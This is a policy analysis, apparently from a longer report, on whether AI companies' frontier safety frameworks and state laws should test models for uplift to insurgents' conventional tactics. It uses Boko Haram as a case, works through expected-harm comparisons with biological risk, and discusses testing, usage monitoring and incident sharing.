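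The risk to people in the war zone is more serious. Samuel writes that villagers in Muri Mafa, Yobe state, reported five ISWAP members to the authorities in July 2024. In September, ISWAP attacked the town and killed at least 86 people. A published case file explaining why an assault failed could reveal that somebody had warned the army, even if it named nobody. Former fighters who describe their old units face a similar danger.

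Armed groups could learn from the results too. In its January 2025 editorial, the Islamic State discussed the weaknesses of the Nigerian army's policy of massing troops in large fortified camps, so its propagandists evidently pay attention to how their opponents fight. If a published table showed that one defence held for 11 months and another for two weeks, they would know which to attack first. Publishing a list of the questions that produced useful advice would be even more harmful.

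The researchers could publish the hazard ratio, its margin of error and the coding rules, but omit place names, types of countermeasure and the content of the advice. Readers couldn't check individual cases, so a second team with access to the original records could recode them and report whether it got the same ratio.

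## Whether uplift assessments should cover conventional tactics

Before releasing a new model, the leading AI companies test how much it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but they do not generally test how much it could help a commander recover from a failed assault. They reserve their most demanding tests for the worst harms a model could contribute to, and an ambush kills far fewer people than an epidemic. Ambushes are common, however, and insurgents have already asked chatbots for help with ordinary fighting.

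### What the present rules cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to test its models and prepare safeguards in three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a research category, meaning OpenAI studies the risk but has set no capability threshold for it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and for automated research. Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of research that could threaten international security if AI greatly accelerated it, but for now Anthropic tests only the automation of AI research. That threshold concerns the work of large, top-tier teams, so the missile cell in Yemen would be far below it. Anthropic (2026) listed this version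 of the policy as current on 2 December.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company complies with California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Framework or law | Size of harm | Weapons named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological for research |
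| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No number; examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | CBRN |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | CBRN |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | CBRN |

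New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

None of these has a category for conventional explosives. Heath (2026) writes in *Closing the Gap* that the companies and the EU code cover "CBRNE", where the E stands for high-yield explosives. But the list OpenAI drew up to comply with the code does not include explosives, so Heath seems to be using the term loosely.

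A conventional attack can easily pass the lower death thresholds. ISWAP's 2024 attack on Muri Mafa, for example, killed at least 86 people. SB 53 would still not cover that attack, even if a chatbot had helped to plan it, because the law also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The two state laws therefore exclude conventional tactics mainly through their lists of dangers.

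Other rules leave a similar gap. Heath found that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, does not treat terrorism as a distinct risk. Microsoft has agreed to let government testers in Britain and the United States examine its models for risks such as criminal misuse, but the agreements do not appear to mention extremism. A bill in the US Congress would require six years of annual intelligence assessments of terrorists' use of AI, but it would not require companies to test their models.

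OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category suggest that tactical adaptation would be hard to add. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and "net new", and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Faster adaptation by insurgents is a plausible route to more deaths, but nobody has published a good way to test for it. Its severity depends on whether OpenAI would add up deaths from many attacks, which the definition of severe harm neither requires nor rules out.

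"Net new" is probably the hardest criterion to meet. The outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. Boko Haram was changing its tactics well before then. A company could argue that chatbots have made the same changes much cheaper, but it would need evidence of the saving.

A fixed baseline would still be useful for conventional tactics. If assessors compare each model only with the one before, they could find almost no uplift ten times in a row and miss a large total gain. Comparing every model with the same older tools avoids this problem.

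### Usage bans and capability tests

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban the use of their models for terrorism. Anthropic clarified its rules in October 2026, partly in response to misuse in weapons development, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The new version took effect on 12 November. A ban gives a company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help the account holder.

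OpenAI and Anthropic run some tests on extremism. Heath reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, lists extremism among the content the model should refuse to produce. Anthropic's red teaming of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which testers tried to make the models misbehave, included extremism as a scenario. Neither company defines extremism in these documents, and the card for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar test.

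These mostly test whether a model will help. To measure capability in a case like the trench, researchers could give mechanics a harmless problem of the same difficulty, let only some of them use the model, and measure how much sooner that group finds a solution.

The consequences also differ, because the company can suspend a user who breaks the rules but has to strengthen its safeguards for everyone when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company required stronger safeguards.

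A company may therefore still address conventional attacks that its framework leaves out. OpenAI notes that its safety measures address many harms below the severe level, and Anthropic leaves such harms to its usage policy. These approaches lack a measurement of uplift and a commitment to act if it is large.

### The case for including them

Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN ones. He notes that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, but nobody has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear terrorist attack. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

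Brobst is right about this, but that doesn't mean AI will help most with the most common kind of attack. For example, a chatbot could make a bombing 1 per cent deadlier and a biological attack twice as likely to succeed.

The next premise, that attackers already use AI, is also sound, and it distinguishes conventional attacks from most of the dangers that companies test for. Juelich's interviews support it for Boko Haram, and Tech Against Terrorism's tracker supports it for individuals and groups elsewhere. CSIS adds a case from India, where investigators reportedly allege that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a rocket. If he did use both, he might have managed without ChatGPT.

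Brobst then argues that better access to information would make conventional attacks much deadlier. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

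These comparisons probably exaggerate what a chatbot could do. By Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel. That information was available in 1995, yet most would-be bombers since then have not matched the attack. The Paris attackers belonged to an organisation that could train and direct them, and a chatbot can't fully replace such an organisation.

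CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers somewhat more competent, a more modest claim that is easier to accept. Untrained people would still fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, but CSIS points out that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks. Boko Haram's factions fit that description.

The last premise is that a group that learns well in an ordinary war may later seek worse weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that skills learned in conflict zones can carry over to catastrophic terrorism. Fighters learn to use a weapon under real conditions and get past countermeasures, which they could not learn from a chatbot alone. The paper cites drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, as an example of how quickly a method can spread.

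Kempkey and colleagues think this transfer of skills is likely to raise the success rate of catastrophic attacks but unlikely to raise the number of attempts. They add that human skill has spread so far, rather than knowledge of AI, and that they are judging the direction of an effect, not its size. According to CSIS, most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in biological attacks, partly because such attacks could kill their own supporters, which is a reason to doubt that many insurgents would make the move. A group's improvement at ambushes therefore seems a poor predictor of biological terrorism, though a group that already wanted a biological weapon would benefit from members who were good at learning from failed experiments.

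### Objections and replies

The companies leave out conventional tactics mainly because each attack does less harm. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Brobst replies that companies should consider a threat's probability as well as its magnitude. This is fair, but whether to cover conventional tactics then depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

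Much of the relevant knowledge is public and has ordinary uses. Brobst argues that easier access makes people more likely to use information, even if they could have found it elsewhere. He imagines militants in Africa who capture a Russian machine gun and use AI to translate the manual into Bambara. They might never have found a human translator, so the AI could add to the harm they do even though the manual was already public.

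His proposed remedy is more doubtful. He wants stronger safeguards against translating technical manuals for weapons and designing replacement parts, but a Ukrainian soldier who captures the same gun needs the same translation, and a historian may need it too. Safeguards on questions about tactics would have a similar problem. An aid worker who asks how to get food along a road where gunmen keep attacking convoys is asking nearly the same question as the road unit. If the model refuses, the aid worker may lose useful advice while the insurgents switch to an open-weight model.

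Companies could exempt people they trust from their filters, as Anthropic already does with its filters for chemical and biological weapons. But a large aid agency can prove who it is far more easily than a village group in Borno organising its own supplies.

This is a good argument against broad refusals, but a much weaker one against testing. A company can measure how much a model helps with planning and then change nothing. But in practice a bad result would put pressure on the company to restrict the model, so test designers should also count how many legitimate questions a restriction would block.

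Another objection is that the evidence is weak. Heath notes that some terrorism scholars regard terrorists' use of AI as experimental and its risks as overstated. He thinks more recent research points the other way, but the research he cites provides much stronger evidence that groups use AI than evidence of how much they gain from it.

Weak evidence is a reason not to hold back a model, but a poor reason not to test it. Companies began testing for biological uplift without waiting for a terrorist to make a biological weapon with a chatbot. But they did so because the possible harm was enormous, and supporters of testing for conventional tactics can't make that argument.

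Testing also takes money and attention from other work. Most experts on insurgency would not otherwise be designing biology tests, but executives who have to read more reports before a release may read each one less carefully. Safeguards can be expensive too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models' own behaviour adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. CSIS expects small gains in conventional attacks to matter, yet it calls for independent testing of AI models only for chemical and biological risks.

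Brobst appeals to the companies' self-interest, warning that a major attack planned with AI could lead to heavy-handed regulation that would cost them more than prevention. That may persuade a company to act, but the publicity an attack would get is a poor guide to how many lives a test would save.

Finally, people disagree about which armed groups are illegitimate. The United States listed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group, as a terrorist organisation until July 2025, when its leader had already been Syria's president for several months. Governments can also abuse the label. Heath mentions that Russia has restricted large technology platforms over alleged misinformation about attacks or support for extremism.

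A capability test can largely avoid this dispute, because how much a model helps a delivery team recover from a setback doesn't depend on anyone's view of rebels. A company still has to face the dispute when deciding whose account to close. It could start with groups on the United Nations sanctions list, which includes Boko Haram. Other groups would be harder to judge, but that is no reason to leave the clear cases alone.

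### Comparing the expected harm

Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula for the harm from terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose insurgents in one country carry out 500 attacks a year, and 30 per cent of them kill somebody, with an average of five deaths in each of those. That makes 750 deaths a year, somewhat more than the 597 that the Global Terrorism Index attributes to the two Boko Haram factions in Nigeria in 2025. If chatbots led to 3 per cent more attacks and made each attack 2 per cent more likely to kill somebody, deaths would rise by about 5 per cent, or 38 a year.

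Now suppose that once every ten years somebody attempts a biological attack capable of killing a million people, and that AI raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The yearly chance of such a disaster rises by one in 10,000. Multiplying that by a million deaths gives an expected 100 extra deaths a year.

On these assumptions, the mass-casualty risk is more than twice as large. Changing one input at a time can reverse the order:

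| Assumption changed | Extra deaths a year, conventional | Expected extra deaths a year, mass-casualty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 100 |
| Conventional deaths rise by 1 per cent | 8 | 100 |
| Conventional deaths rise by 20 per cent | 150 | 100 |
| Conventional attacks kill 7,500 a year | 375 | 100 |
| Yearly chance of disaster rises by one in 100,000 | 38 | 10 |
| The disaster kills 10 million | 38 | 1,000 |

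The two risks are equal when conventional deaths rise by about 13 per cent from 750 a year, or by 1.3 per cent from 7,500 a year.

The larger death toll is a fairer comparison, because the biological attack could happen anywhere, while the 750 deaths are in one country. But chatbots would help only the groups that use them. If those groups caused a fifth of the 7,500 deaths, a 5 per cent rise in the number they kill would mean 75 extra deaths.

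Faster adaptation may increase deaths by less than people expect. In the earlier example of an army that introduces a countermeasure every January, insurgents who adapted in two months instead of six would raise their average success over the year by about 8 per cent. If there are 750 deaths a year and deaths are proportional to success, that means about 63 more deaths. Adapting in five months instead of six would mean about 16 more.

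Researchers could improve the conventional estimate by studying real setbacks, but the mass-casualty estimate is much harder to check. Fifty years without such an attack would rule out only a yearly chance above about 6 per cent, so the historical record can't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. Any confident claim about which risk is larger therefore depends mostly on a judgement about that yearly chance.

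An average also does not show that a million deaths in one year could overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause many more deaths. It is therefore reasonable to give the biological risk extra weight. The worst case could also be much worse than a million deaths, so biological tests should probably keep their priority.

Conventional tests can still be worth the money. Suppose a testing programme costs $5 million a year and leads to safeguards that prevent a tenth of the 38 extra deaths. Each life saved would cost about $1.3 million, whereas US regulators often value preventing a death at more than $10 million. If insurgents switched to other models and the safeguards prevented only a hundredth of the deaths, the cost would rise to about $13 million per life. The value of testing therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can act on the results.

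### What companies and governments could do

A release threshold would be the most demanding change. It would require a company to strengthen its safeguards or delay release if a model gave more than a set amount of help with conventional tactics. This would be hard to justify now, because there is no test that predicts real gains by armed groups and no evidence that restricting one model reduces those gains when other models are available.

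Setting the threshold would also be hard. If the chatbots in Juelich's study were already good enough to shorten a group's adaptation lag, almost every current model would meet a threshold set at their level. Justifying a higher threshold would require evidence that better models give armed groups substantially more help.

Routine testing without a threshold is easier to defend. The benchmarks so far mainly measure whether models answer harmful requests. Heath describes a 2024 study from West Point, the US military academy, that covered 2,250 requests, and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both, but neither was recurring. He proposes regular red teaming by experts from inside and outside the companies, with both public and confidential results.

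Companies should add a test of recovery from failure, such as the delivery game. A pilot with reasonably consistent results would be enough to justify paying for regular rounds. Companies should keep confidential any ranking of models by usefulness to insurgents, since a commander could use it to choose a model.

OpenAI could cover conventional tactics within its existing framework by making conventional planning a research category. That would commit the company to studying the threat and improving the measurements without setting a release threshold. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so this would be a convenient time to add the category.

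Usage monitoring is the more direct way to find armed groups. Brobst wants companies to work with law enforcement and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, even when a conversation does not immediately break the rules. This is difficult because fighters make up a tiny share of users. Suppose a million people ask about vehicle repairs, defences or failed plans, and 100 of them are fighters. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 fighters and about 10,000 other people.

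Human reviewers could narrow that list using payment details, locations and links to known accounts, but they would have to read many innocent people's messages. Before expanding such monitoring, a company should know how often its flags are right and whether closing accounts slows a group down. CSIS recommends judicial review and transparent oversight for AI-driven surveillance. Both would be especially important in countries where the police treat critics as terrorists.

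Business customers often want the AI company to keep none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the data needed for monitoring in cloud storage the customer controls. This system could help catch someone using a company's stolen login, but it is less relevant to a commander with an ordinary personal account.

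Shared incident reporting would let companies compare what they find. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an existing industry body for this kind of work. GIFCT (2025) describes regular sessions where member companies exchange information about threats, and a working group on AI. Heath points out that the forum's shared database is designed to recognise terrorist images and videos, not patterns in how people misuse a model. He proposes a new channel for companies and governments to collect reports, check them and share the results.

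Governments would also have to contribute, because they often know about an attack before a company can connect it to an account. War on the Rocks cites several proposals for sharing national-security intelligence with AI developers, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that calls for defending against AI-enabled threats. Boko Haram, the Yemen cell and the public tracker already provide enough credible cases to make sharing worthwhile, even without proof that chatbots have helped insurgents adapt faster.

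The reports would be much more useful if they recorded when the group suffered a setback, when it first asked for help and when it next succeeded, because researchers could then estimate how long it took to adapt. Companies could agree now, with little effort, on a format that includes these dates and omits the details of the advice.

Making no change would be right if chatbots made little difference to conventional fighting, or if account closures already dealt with the problem. A large field study that found no meaningful change in adaptation lags would be good evidence for the first, and prompt detection of most known groups would support the second. Until either kind of evidence exists, the main argument for no change is the cost of finding out, which is low for dated incident reports and a small pilot test.
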